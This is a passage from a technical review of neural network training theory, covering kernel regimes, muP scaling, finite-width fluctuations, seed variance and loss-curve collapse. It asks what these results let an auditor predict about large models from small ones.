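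Vyas and colleagues disputed that the kernel settles into a slower phase after a few epochs. On a log-log plot of the kernel's error against training time, the error barely fell for about half an epoch and then fell at a constant rate through most of training. This is compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements, because the same curve can look like a sudden slowdown on ordinary axes. Kernels from epochs 10 and 32 still had worse exponents than the network, which suggests that an auditor could not calculate the rest of training from an early checkpoint's kernel.

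The kernel at the end of training does much better. When Vyas and colleagues fitted it to the same training data, its accuracy was very close to the network's. But getting that kernel requires training the network first.

### Why more width does not close the gap

Vyas and colleagues tested whether these networks were too narrow to behave like the infinite-width kernel by training networks with 16 and 1,024 channels. The exponents were 0.276 and 0.279, both clearly better than the kernel's 0.213. The 64-fold increase in width did not bring the network closer to the kernel.

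With the training set fixed at 4,000 pictures, widening the network at first reduced its error but then increased it towards the kernel's, so widening eventually makes the theory correct by making the network worse. Performance declined more strongly in a second task, classifying house numbers as odd or even, which used 1,000 training pictures and widths up to 4,096.

This happens because a network that can't adapt its random starting features to the data needs more examples to reach the same accuracy. Vyas and colleagues point out that matching the kernel also requires a width much larger than the number of training examples. In practice, the width is usually much smaller. GPT-3, for example, trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, millions of times its width.

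Besides width, the scale of a network's output affects which regime it trains in. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and turned towards the directions that the three-neuron network used. With the same width and task but a constant of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The alternative scaling that keeps features changing at infinite width uses this effect by shrinking the output in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

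### Features in finite networks and their kernels

Vyas and colleagues trained networks with the 1/√n scaling, and these networks outperformed the kernels because their finite width allowed their features to change. This supports Roberts and Yaida's view that finite networks learn features under that scaling.

Some extensions of the kernel picture, including the one in Roberts and Yaida's textbook, let the kernel change but treat the higher-order quantities that govern its change as fixed. In the same paper, Vyas and colleagues found that these quantities also changed significantly, and that adding them at their initial values was not enough to match the trained network. They tested small image classifiers, which leaves open how well the first correction works for a large transformer with a small L/n.

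*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) also gives evidence that a kernel can contain information about learned features before training. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Such networks solve the problem with sine and cosine waves. The strongest patterns in the trained network's kernel formed two blocks. The first matched the waves in the first layer with a score of 27.5 out of 28, and it already overlapped with them before training. The second matched the waves that represent the sum with a score of 26.5, but this match appeared only during training.

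A small transformer trained on the same kind of task used waves at only a few frequencies, and the seed determined which ones. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, the kernel's strongest patterns matched grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the model's internal activity did. Lin notes that none of these models was in the kernel regime. The kernel is used here to inspect an already trained network.

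### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear process

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so it may change them too little to alter the kernel much. Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks. They gave it 16 or 64 training examples per class and drew five random training sets for each task. Most of their tests used prompts that turned the task into filling a blank, such as "It was [blank]" for a film review, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers.

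They counted a task as showing kernel behavior if it passed three tests:

- The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2.

Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. On one set of film reviews, with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel 89.2%. On sorting questions by type, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. The kernel also did poorly on two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

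Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to prompts that didn't resemble the text the model had learned from. For example, the prompt for question types was just a colon. Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. Learning rates also mattered. On a news-classification task, the kernel did well, but the best learning rate for fine-tuning took the model outside the kernel regime.

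The thresholds are lenient. A linear approximation can pass even if it misses almost half of the improvement, and a kernel can pass even if its entries change by more than their original size. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. An approximation that misses half of the effect of fine-tuning could easily miss the behavior that matters to an auditor.

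They do prove that fine-tuning approaches kernel behavior as width grows, provided that the pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, also gets ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. The model then has little left to learn, so its features need not change much. This assumption is plausible when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, but much less plausible when a developer uses it to reverse a habit, such as complying with harmful requests.

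*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) relies on a weaker form of stability than a fixed kernel to analyze how a training step on one response changes the probability of another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits this influence into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and its target, the similarity of the two examples as measured by the kernel, and a term that comes from converting scores into probabilities. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland checked that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This stability is too weak to justify the closed-form solution.

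It still explains some odd results. Direct preference optimization, a common fine-tuning method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of a rejected answer that is already very unlikely can also lower the probability of almost every other answer, including the preferred one. The probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. Auditors can look for this effect, but the analysis does not give the final probability of a particular harmful answer.

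*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) also reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps a very stable direction, so training mostly amplifies features the model already had. Developers can also bring a fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, as Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2025).

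If fine-tuning stayed in the kernel regime, its results would depend very little on the seed. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so f₀ is identical, and the order of the examples hardly matters when the steps are small enough. Methods that add new random weights are an exception. Fraser and colleagues found that the safety of fine-tuned models differed between seeds, which does not fit this prediction well unless the differences were mostly noise in the answers.

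## What does theory predict for wide networks that learn features?

In the kernel regime, the features of a very wide network hardly change. Dividing the output by n instead of √n keeps them changing at any width. For a network with one hidden layer, the output is then

f(x) = (1/n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Before training, the neurons' contributions are random and mostly cancel, so the output is about 1/√n. To reach a target of order 1, the neurons have to shift in a consistent direction. Each has only a 1/n share of the output, so if they all shifted by 1/√n, the output would also change by only 1/√n. They therefore have to shift by an amount of order 1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about 1/n, so the developer also raises the learning rate in proportion to n. A typical weight then moves by an amount comparable to its own size, however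 wide the network is.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, put both scalings into one formula. They divide the output by γn and multiply the learning rate by γ²n, where n is the network's width and γ sets how strongly features change. Features keep changing as the network widens if γ stays fixed, but the formula becomes the kernel scaling if γ shrinks like 1/√n.

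Under the new 1/n scaling, the random output of the untrained network also vanishes as n grows. In the kernel regime, this output still makes runs with different seeds differ. Without it, every random draw of the starting weights leads to the same trained function in the limit, provided that the runs see the same examples in the same order.

### Neurons as a cloud of particles

A hidden neuron in this network is fully specified by its own weights, so we can draw it as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The network is a cloud of n points, and its output is an average over the cloud. During training with a squared-error loss and small steps, each point moves with

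velocity = average over the training data of (y − f(x)) × (gradient of the neuron's contribution on x)

where y is the correct output for x. The other neurons enter this formula only through f(x), and f(x) is an average over all of them. In a network of 10,000 neurons, any single one supplies a ten-thousandth of it. As n grows, the cloud turns into a smooth density and f(x) stops being random, so the density follows a deterministic equation. Physicists call this a mean-field limit, because each particle responds to the average of all the others.

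The law of large numbers argument for width relies on neurons being close to independent, and training makes them depend on one another. In this setting, however, each neuron is affected by the others only through an average over all of them. That average is almost free of randomness, so the neurons stay nearly independent. Mathematicians call this "propagation of chaos", where "chaos" means independence.

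Sometimes the whole cloud reduces to a couple of numbers. Suppose the network has no nonlinear function and trains on a single example whose correct output is 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that its training depends only on the output f and the kernel value K of the example with itself. With learning rate η, one step gives

new f = f + ηK(1 − f) + η²γ²f(1 − f)²

new K = K + 4ηγ²f(1 − f) + η²γ²K(1 − f)²

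Calculating f and K at infinite width doesn't require drawing any random weights. At the start, f is 0 and K is 2. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first step takes f to 0.20 and K to 2.02, and the second takes them to 0.36 and 2.10. If the steps are small, K² − 4γ²f² stays constant, so K ends at 2√(1 + γ²). That is 2.83 for γ = 1 but only 2.01 for γ = 0.1, which is close to the fixed kernel of the previous section.

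### Deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron in a middle layer has n incoming weights, so the space that holds the cloud would grow with the width. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead use dynamical mean-field theory, which tracks two tables of averages for each layer. One records how similar the layer's features are for any two inputs at any two moments of training, and the other does the same for the gradient signals that travel backwards through the network.

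At infinite width, both tables are deterministic, and every neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from the same random process. The process depends on the tables, and the tables are averages over the process, so a program must solve for both together. It can start with a guess for the tables, simulate many single neurons, average the results to get better tables, and repeat until the tables stop changing.

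The tables need two moments in time because training never replaces the random starting matrices. Each step sends signals forwards and gradients backwards through the same matrices, so signals late in training depend on earlier updates. This dependence makes the equations much harder to solve than the layer-by-layer rules for untrained networks.

### The muP scaling rules

Maximal update parameterization, or muP, applies the same idea to every layer of a deep network. The rules below are for plain gradient descent when the starting weights have size 1 and the scale factors appear separately.

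| Quantity | Kernel scaling | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on each hidden layer's sums | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Factor on the output | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to n |
| Size of the untrained output | order 1 | about 1/√n |
| Change in a hidden neuron's total during training | about 1/√n | order 1 |

In the middle layers of a muP network, each weight still moves by only about 1/√n. But a neuron there adds up n inputs, and the changes in its weights are correlated with the signals that caused them. The resulting change in the sum has n terms, each about 1/√n (from the weight) times 1/√n (from the scale factor), which add up to order 1.

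Bordelon and Pehlevan note that the rules extend to convolutional, recurrent and attention layers. Adam, the training algorithm that most language-model developers use, rescales each weight's gradient, so it needs different learning-rate rules.

Developers like muP because the best learning rate stays about the same as the model gets wider, so they can tune it on a small model. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) offers an explanation based on deep linear networks. The largest learning rate that keeps training stable depends on the strongest pattern in the kernel, which grows in nearly the same way at every width under muP, but in a way that depends strongly on width under the kernel scaling. This makes the learning rate predictable across model sizes, which is much weaker than making the model's behavior predictable.

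### What finite width adds

Real networks have finite width, so their averages differ slightly from the infinite-width values. Write q for the whole collection of outputs and tables over the course of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from the fact that the probability of a given q across random starting weights is proportional to

e^(n × S(q))

where the function S is largest at the infinite-width solution. Suppose some other q has an S that is lower by 0.01. At a width of 100, it is less likely than the infinite-width solution by a factor of about 2.7. At a width of 10,000, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. The distribution therefore narrows around the solution as n grows, with a spread of about 1/√n and a variance of about 1/n. The variance has the form

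covariance of q ≈ (1/n) × D⁻¹κ(D⁻¹)ᵀ

Here κ is the noise directly from averaging over a limited number of neurons, and D describes how a disturbance in one quantity affects the others, in later layers and at later times. Unlike the textbook expansion by Roberts and Yaida, this calculation does not assume that features change only a little.

The two-number example shows how feature learning can reduce the noise. In this example, width affects only the starting values. With γ = 1 and 10,000 neurons, f starts within about 0.01 of zero and K within about 0.02 of 2, so K has a relative spread of 1%. By the end of training, K rises to 2.83 and its spread falls to about 0.014, or 0.5% of K. For other values of γ, training divides the relative spread by 1 + γ².

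Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. They trained 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 on a single example, and the variances closely matched their theory. The variance of the output on the training example first rose, then disappeared as every network learned the right answer. On a second, related input, the networks still disagreed after training, but less so when γ was larger. The variance between seeds also fell in networks of width 500 trained with a large learning rate η. In these networks, the kernel grew until it reached 2/η, beyond which each step would overshoot by more than the error it corrects, and then hovered around that value.

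Depth and data counteract the reduction in variance from feature learning. In a four-layer linear network, feature variance accumulated from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning (larger γ) widened the gap in variance between early and late layers. It also raised the peak variance of the training error, although it had lowered this peak in the shallow network. However, the final kernel's variance relative to its squared mean was still lower with stronger feature learning.

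Even in a shallow network, the effect of finite width depends on the number of training examples, P. For a linear network whose training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, the variance adds an amount of order P/n to the training error, and the first correction is no longer accurate when P is comparable to n. Language models train on far more tokens than they have neurons in a layer. Their tokens are not all perpendicular, so P/n probably overstates the effect, but a large n alone does not guarantee that a 1/n correction is small for them.

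### The tests on CIFAR-10

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, with eight seeds at each width and γ = 0.2. Wider networks made smaller errors, and their outputs consistently varied less between seeds when Bordelon and Pehlevan compared networks at equal training accuracy. After the same number of training steps, the wider networks' outputs varied more, which seems to contradict the theory, but these networks learned faster and so were at a later stage of learning.

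Averaging the eight networks at each width did not remove the effect of width, because the average of the narrow networks also learned more slowly and made larger errors. This gap between an average of many narrow networks and one very wide network is called narrow-width bias. In wide networks, the speed of learning differed from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/n, as predicted, but this rule failed below a width of about 100. The rule held better on a smaller set of pictures, which fits the result about P/n.

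This means an auditor can't replace testing the large model with training a small one several times and averaging the results. Averaging removes the variation between random seeds, but not the effects of the model's small size.

### Calculating the spread without retraining

The usual way to measure how much a prediction depends on the seed is to train many networks. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give a formula for the answer in very wide networks with one hidden layer. They build on a theorem that the output at any input x, after a fixed amount of training, is approximately

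output ≈ infinite-width output + (1/√n) × (a Gaussian random number with mean zero)

and they calculate the variance of the Gaussian number. It has two parts, one from the random starting weights and one from the random choice of training examples.

To find both parts of the variance, they first calculate how much the final prediction at x would change if there were slightly more neurons at a given point of the cloud at an earlier moment. An equation solved backwards from the end of training gives this influence for every point and moment. The first part is the variance of the influence at time zero over the random starting weights. For the second, they calculate how much a single training example at each moment would change the final prediction, take the variance over examples, and add it up over training.

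They tested the formula on networks that learned the curve y = x³ from noisy examples, and compared its results with those from 20,000 trained networks of 2,000 neurons each. The formula required only one network of 10,000 neurons, as a stand-in for the infinite-width cloud, plus a backward calculation for each of 25 values of x. The two sets of results agreed well in shape and size. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the randomness of the stand-in, since the formula's results varied somewhat across 16 different stand-ins.

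This directly answers the question about training runs, for one input at a time. But each neuron in the experiment had only two weights, and the backward calculation used a grid over their possible values. A grid with 100 points per weight has 10,000 points for two weights and 10²⁰ for ten, and a neuron in a large language model has thousands of weights. The theorem also assumes smooth neurons and a new example at every training step. Descours and colleagues present the experiment as a first check on a simple case.

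### How long a finite network stays close

A network of finite width starts near its infinite-width limit, but small differences could grow during training. The traditional proof pairs each neuron with a copy that moves as the neuron would in the infinite network. If the distance between neuron and copy can grow by a fixed percentage per unit of time, the squared gap between the finite and infinite networks' outputs is at most about e^(kt)/n after time t, where n is the number of neurons and k is a constant. With k = 1, e^(kt) reaches 485 million at t = 20. The network would then need hundreds of millions of neurons for the guarantee to be useful, and for longer training the guarantee soon becomes useless.

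The 2025 theorem by Glasgow and colleagues replaces the exponential with a power of the training time and the input dimension d, so the gap in the output shrinks like 1/√n with a much smaller factor in front. Their argument relies on a property of the problems they study, where a small displacement of a neuron grows quickly only while the neuron is moving quickly. The theorem requires that neurons disturb one another little on average, because they could otherwise pass errors from one to the next and restore exponential growth. The small target network must also have a suitable symmetry, and neurons that come close to one of its neurons must be pulled towards that neuron.

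They verify these conditions for targets that depend on a single direction in the input and give only a faint signal at the start of training. In the easiest case it covers, the theorem requires at least d⁵² neurons, where d is the number of input dimensions. For ten dimensions, that is 10⁵² neurons. The result shows that the required width need not grow exponentially with training time, but it gives no usable width for a real network.

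Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a bound that holds for all training times at once. It depends on how fast the infinitely wide network learns. Suppose its loss, measured above the lowest achievable value, falls like t^(−c) with c greater than 2. Up to factors that depend on the input dimension, and logarithms, the squared gap between the finite and infinite networks is then at most

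n^(−c/6) if c is below 6, and 1/n if c is 6 or more

For c = 3 this is 1/√n, so halving the typical gap takes 16 times as many neurons. For c = 6 or more, it takes four times as many. The theorem covers smooth networks with one hidden layer, and versions of it allow for finite training sets and finite step sizes. Chen and colleagues had already studied long training times, but they let the width go to infinity first, which avoids the errors that build up in a network of fixed width.

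The proof works because neurons become less sensitive to displacement as the loss falls. After a certain time, both networks are close to the correct function and their losses do not rise again, so their outputs must be close to each other. Glasgow and Bruna therefore no longer need to track the neurons, which may keep drifting away from their counterparts. An auditor who examines individual neurons could not rely on this theorem, even where it guarantees nearly identical outputs.

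It also allows rare differences, because the gap is an average over inputs like those in training. With an average squared gap of one millionth, two networks could still differ by one unit on one input in a million.

The condition on the loss is also demanding. With c above 2, ten times as much training must cut the remaining loss by a factor of more than 100, and language models improve far more slowly than that. The bound also grows exponentially with the length of any initial period in which the loss hardly falls. Glasgow and Bruna simulated networks of up to 32,768 neurons to estimate the infinite-width loss. It fell fast enough in most cases, but not for the least smooth target with two-dimensional inputs.

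### How much of this carries over to transformers

A transformer can grow by adding attention heads, which move information between tokens, as well as neurons. Many recent models can also add experts, sub-networks of which only a few process each token. A theory can average over heads or experts as it does over neurons, but there are far fewer of them. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 but only 96 heads per layer. If fluctuations shrink like one over the square root of the number of units, they would be about 1% for the neurons and 10% for the heads. The theorems above also assume smooth functions, but a small change in a token's signal can abruptly switch it to a different expert.

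Depth needs its own scaling rules. Lauditi and colleagues mention CompleteP, an extension of muP that aims to keep training comparable across depths as well as widths. Glasgow and Bruna cite studies of propagation of chaos in deep transformers, but the particles in those studies are the tokens in the context, not the neurons, so the results become more accurate with longer inputs rather than wider models.

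Lauditi and colleagues also compared the theory with trained models. For infinitely wide networks that train for a fixed number of steps, it predicts that training adds a few strong directions to each random weight matrix and leaves the rest of the matrix statistically unchanged. Residual networks on CIFAR-10 fit this well, and a network of width 256 developed much like one of width 2,048. GPT-style language models and networks that sorted images into many classes did not fit, because training reshaped the bulk of the matrix. They attribute this to the number of outputs, since a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. They reproduced the effect in a simplified linear network, where the largest values in the matrix still converged once the network was wide enough. So language models may well have a predictable wide limit, though a less simple one than the limit that describes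 small image classifiers.

### Deterministic but expensive

Bordelon and Pehlevan's general formula for the variance has a single definite solution, but computing it can be impractical. It requires storing and inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows like T⁴P⁴, for T training steps and P examples. With only 100 of each, the matrix has 10¹⁶ entries and takes up about 40 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

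In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) note that theories that track a full table of similarities for each layer are very hard to solve numerically. They replace each table with a single number, using an unproven approximation. For networks with 200 neurons per layer, up to about ten layers and around 1,000 examples, the predicted errors agreed well with simulations, although deviations appeared when depth and dataset were both large. They used Bayesian inference instead of ordinary training. In their calculations, the 1/n output scaling improved accuracy mainly by reducing variance, and much less by changing the average prediction.

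These calculations all also need the training data, or at least a way to sample from its distribution, because every neuron's velocity is an average over that data. Developers rarely give outsiders the full training set of a frontier model. Even with complete access, often the practical way to find out what the infinite-width equations predict is to train a very wide network and observe the result, as Descours et al. and Glasgow and Bruna did in their experiments.

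## Do trained networks of different widths behave alike?

Under muP, networks of different widths should approach the same trained function as they get wider, but the theory gives no usable figure for how wide they have to be. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, looked for that figure by training the same designs at many widths and comparing them throughout training. (Nikhil Vyas also worked on the 2022 comparison of networks with kernels, but with different colleagues.)

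Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the researchers used their widest network as a stand-in. They counted a property as consistent if it changed less with each increase in width and the narrower networks steadily approached the widest one.

### The widths needed

In the main experiments, the networks were trained on each example once, or on heavily altered versions of it, so they had little chance to memorize. The table shows roughly how wide a network had to be before its loss curve matched those of wider ones.

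| Dataset | Network | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | four passes, altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | four-layer transformer | one pass | 4,000 |

CIFAR-5M contains about five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet training set contains about a million photographs. Wikitext-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and the transformer's task was to fill in hidden words in them. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network that classifies images.

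All three widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. But the harder tasks needed wider networks, and Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million words, less than a thousandth of the text that GPT-3 trained on.

They also trained GPT-2-style models on 2.5 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. The loss curves matched early in training and separated later, and those of wider networks matched for longer. The same happened on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, so any figure for the width needed for networks to behave alike applies only to a particular length of training.

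### Agreement on single predictions

Two networks can have the same loss and still fail on different inputs, so Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs on individual test points. They compared logits, the scores a network gives each possible answer before the scores are converted into probabilities. For a given test picture or hidden word, the correct answer's logit changed in nearly the same way during training in all of the widest networks. Across the test set, the typical difference between a network's logit and the widest network's shrank as width increased.

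This is much stronger evidence than matching losses, and it bears directly on whether tests of one model carry over to another. But the distance is an average over inputs, which can hide rare disagreements, and the language comparison used only 100 test points. The experiments therefore show agreement on averages and typical predictions, but not whether it extends to the unusual prompts that worry an auditor.

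The agreement also depends on muP. Convolutional networks with the kernel scaling trained more slowly and performed worse as they got wider, and they approached their limit more slowly than muP networks did. Under the standard scaling, the widest transformers barely learned, because a learning rate that suited narrow networks was too large for them.

### Agreement inside the networks

Vyas and colleagues compared the distribution of neurons' totals within a layer. Before training it was a bell curve, as the theory of random networks predicts. After training, the ResNets' distribution had shifted and was no longer a bell curve, but its shape was nearly the same at every large width. The layers' similarity tables, which record how similarly a network responds to the two inputs in each pair, also converged.

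In transformers, the attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on every other token, became nearly identical as width grew. They are easier to compare across widths than individual neurons because their dimensions depend on text length, not network width.

With a large learning rate and small batches of examples, the loss jumps up and down from step to step. Early in training on CIFAR-5M, muP networks of different widths that saw the same batches had jumps in loss at the same steps and of similar size.

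Vyas and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore study the inner workings of large models through the infinite-width limit. An auditor could reasonably study a smaller model instead and apply the findings to the large one if they concern properties of a whole layer, such as its distribution of totals or its similarity table. But a particular neuron in one network may not have a counterpart in the other.

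### Why small differences grow

A simplified version of an argument in their paper explains why the agreement ends. Suppose a network's error after training time t is e^(−Kt), where K is the kernel, here a single number. At a finite width n, the kernel is slightly smaller, K × (1 − a/n) for some constant a. Then

error at width n ÷ error at infinite width = e^(aKt/n)

Suppose that a/n is 0.01, so the kernel is 1% too small. The narrower network's error is then 1% larger than it should be when Kt = 1, 11% larger when Kt = 10, and 2.7 times as large when Kt = 100. Doubling the width halves a/n, so the error takes twice as long to reach the same relative gap.

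In real networks, the effect of width late in training is more complicated. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, a power law fitted the training loss very closely:

loss = D + C × n^(−β)

Here n is the width, and C, D and β are fitted constants. The good fit suggests that the loss approaches a limit, D, as width grows. The first correction to infinite width would give β = 1 for every task, but the measured exponents were well away from 1 and differed between the two tasks. Expansions in powers of 1/n therefore did not describe these networks late in training.

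### Seed variance and narrow-width bias

To find out where the remaining disagreement came from, Vyas and colleagues trained several networks at each width and averaged their outputs. The networks had different random starting weights but saw the same data in the same order. (A new seed in an ordinary training run usually changes both, so their seed variance may understate the variation an auditor would meet.)

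Seed variance fell in proportion to 1/n. Averaging helped narrow networks, but a single wide network still beat an average of many narrow ones. The gap that remains after averaging, called narrow-width bias, was much larger than the narrow networks' seed variance, and it was larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, the benefit of averaging leveled off after three networks, so adding more would not have closed the gap.

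The kernel may explain the bias. It determines which patterns in the data a network learns quickly and which it learns slowly. In small networks that learned a quadratic function, the speeds were almost the same at every width, but the patterns changed, so more of the target function lay in the slow patterns when the network was narrow. The kernels of the trained ResNets showed the same shift. Narrow networks are therefore all slow to learn roughly the same things, so averaging them does not reduce the bias.

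For typical predictions, a wide model trained once is a fairly good guide to how the same model would behave if trained again from different starting weights. A small model is a less reliable guide to a large one, no matter how many times a developer trains the small one.

Some evidence suggests that larger language models also agree better across seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that their models grew more alike at first and then less alike, and that only the larger ones became more alike again later in training. The researchers compared the full next-token probabilities, which is a more complete test than comparing the logit of the correct answer. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry content. An auditor who wants to know what a model will say about a dangerous subject cares mostly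 about the rare and content words. The models also differed in overall size, so width was not the only possible cause.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Width has a more surprising effect when researchers average the weights of two networks rather than just their outputs. The averaged network usually performs poorly. The fifth neuron in one network may detect an edge while the fifth neuron in the other detects a color, so their average detects neither. Earlier methods therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging.

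Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged without first reordering their neurons. They trained the two image classifiers in each pair separately, then averaged their weights entry by entry. At 16 to 32 times the usual width, the averaged network's accuracy was only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals. In three of four cases, reordering the neurons first gave a worse result.

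To see how this can work, let A and B be the two networks' weight matrices in some layer, and let a and b be the signals that arrive there. Suppose the averaged network receives a scaled-down sum of both signals, s × (a + b). Its layer then computes

½(A + B) × s(a + b) = (s/2) × [Aa + Bb + Ab + Ba]

The first two terms in the brackets are what the original networks compute. In the other two, one network's weights act on the other network's signals. If these cross terms are close to zero, and the nonlinear function treats the remaining two terms almost separately, the layer outputs the sum of the two original signals at half the size. Each later layer halves the signals again, so the final output is the sum of the two networks' outputs, greatly reduced in size.

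The shrinking does not change which answer has the highest score, but it makes the network far less confident. The averaged network therefore had a high loss until Ito and colleagues multiplied its logits by a constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test set.

The cross terms are small because each trained weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions, and in a wide layer, two small sets of directions from separate training runs overlap little. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, which made the matrices respond to more directions, so width alone was not enough to produce it.

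The averaging works because the two wide networks, trained from different seeds, use different directions and do not interfere with each other. It therefore does not show that they are nearly the same network. The averaged network behaves like a vote between two models, which can be accurate even when the models often disagree. The experiments were limited to small image tasks because the method needs networks that are very wide relative to the problem they solve.

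### An exception for repeated data

Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths agreed less when trained for many passes over the same data, in this case a subset of 200,000 CIFAR-5M images. As width increased, seed variance and narrow-width bias both approached zero on images outside the training set, but neither approached zero on the training images, even at the largest widths.

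The comparison used a logarithmic scale because the training errors were close to zero by then. On that scale, networks with losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 look far apart, although both get almost every picture right. Some of this disagreement would make no practical difference.

In a harsher test, networks were trained on 50,000 pictures, half of which had unreliable labels. The networks memorized the wrong labels, and wide networks now also disagreed on new pictures. Averages of narrow networks sometimes beat averages of wider ones, the reverse of the usual order. On ImageNet, the loss curves for different widths of another convolutional design also moved sharply apart after about five passes through the data.

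These experiments suggest that a smaller model is least reliable as a substitute for a larger one on examples repeated in the training data. This matters when auditing what a model has memorized, such as personal details or copyrighted text, because such material often appears in the training data many times.

### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

The networks compared so far all received the same amount of training. Developers usually train larger models on more data, since training a large model on too little data wastes computing power. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when model size and training length grow together.

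They trained transformers with muP at widths from 768 to 2,048, all with three blocks of layers. These had about 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict either the next piece of a CIFAR-5M picture or the next move in a chess game. For each size, they estimated the training length that makes the best use of computing power. They then rescaled each loss curve:

rescaled loss = (loss after a fraction x of training − L₀) ÷ (final loss − L₀)

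L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of training or extra size could remove. After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes lay almost exactly on top of one another, which Qiu and colleagues call "collapse". They also saw it in fully connected networks on an artificial task, and in transformers made deeper instead of wider.

The derivation is short. It begins with a formula that fits many loss curves when the learning rate is constant:

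L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the number of training tokens and p is the number of parameters, both in units chosen to absorb the constants. The t term is the loss due to limited training, and the p term is the loss due to limited size.

The computing power needed is proportional to t × p, so on a fixed budget, a 1% larger model gets about 1% less data. The larger size lowers the p term by 1% of ν × p^(−ν), while the lost data raises the t term by 1% of μ × t^(−μ). At the best split, the two effects cancel:

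μ × t^(−μ) = ν × p^(−ν)

At the end of training, the t term is therefore always r times the p term, where r = ν/μ. After only a fraction x of training, the t term is larger than its final value by a factor of x^(−μ). The rescaled loss is then

[r × x^(−μ) × p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)] ÷ [r × p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)] = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) ÷ (r + 1)

The model's size, p, has dropped out, so every model follows the same curve.

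For example, let μ and ν both be ½, so that r = 1. A model with p = 100 trains until t = 100. Its removable loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 a quarter of the way through training and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the end. A model with p = 10,000 trains until t = 10,000, and its removable loss is 0.03 a quarter of the way through and 0.02 at the end. Each model's removable loss at the quarter mark is 1.5 times its final value.

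In practice, developers lower the learning rate during training, which makes the curves deviate from this formula. Qiu and colleagues showed with a simple model of training noise that the deviation is nearly the same for every network size, so the curves still coincide.

When the learning rate falls to zero, the rescaled loss curves of models of different sizes match extremely closely. For up to the last half of training, they differed by less than the unrescaled loss varied between seeds at a single size. Rescaling contributes to this close match because it divides each curve by that run's own final loss. If an unlucky seed leaves a run's loss 2% too high both late in training and at the end, the division removes the 2%, but the seed comparison still includes it. The shape of the curve is therefore easier to predict than its height, but models of different sizes don't necessarily agree better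 than two seeds of the same model.

The collapse is also sensitive to training choices. It disappeared in the fully connected networks when Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for all widths instead of muP, even where the final losses of the smaller networks hardly changed. It also disappeared in the chess models when they increased the amount of data too quickly with model size.

### Equal training time and equal progress

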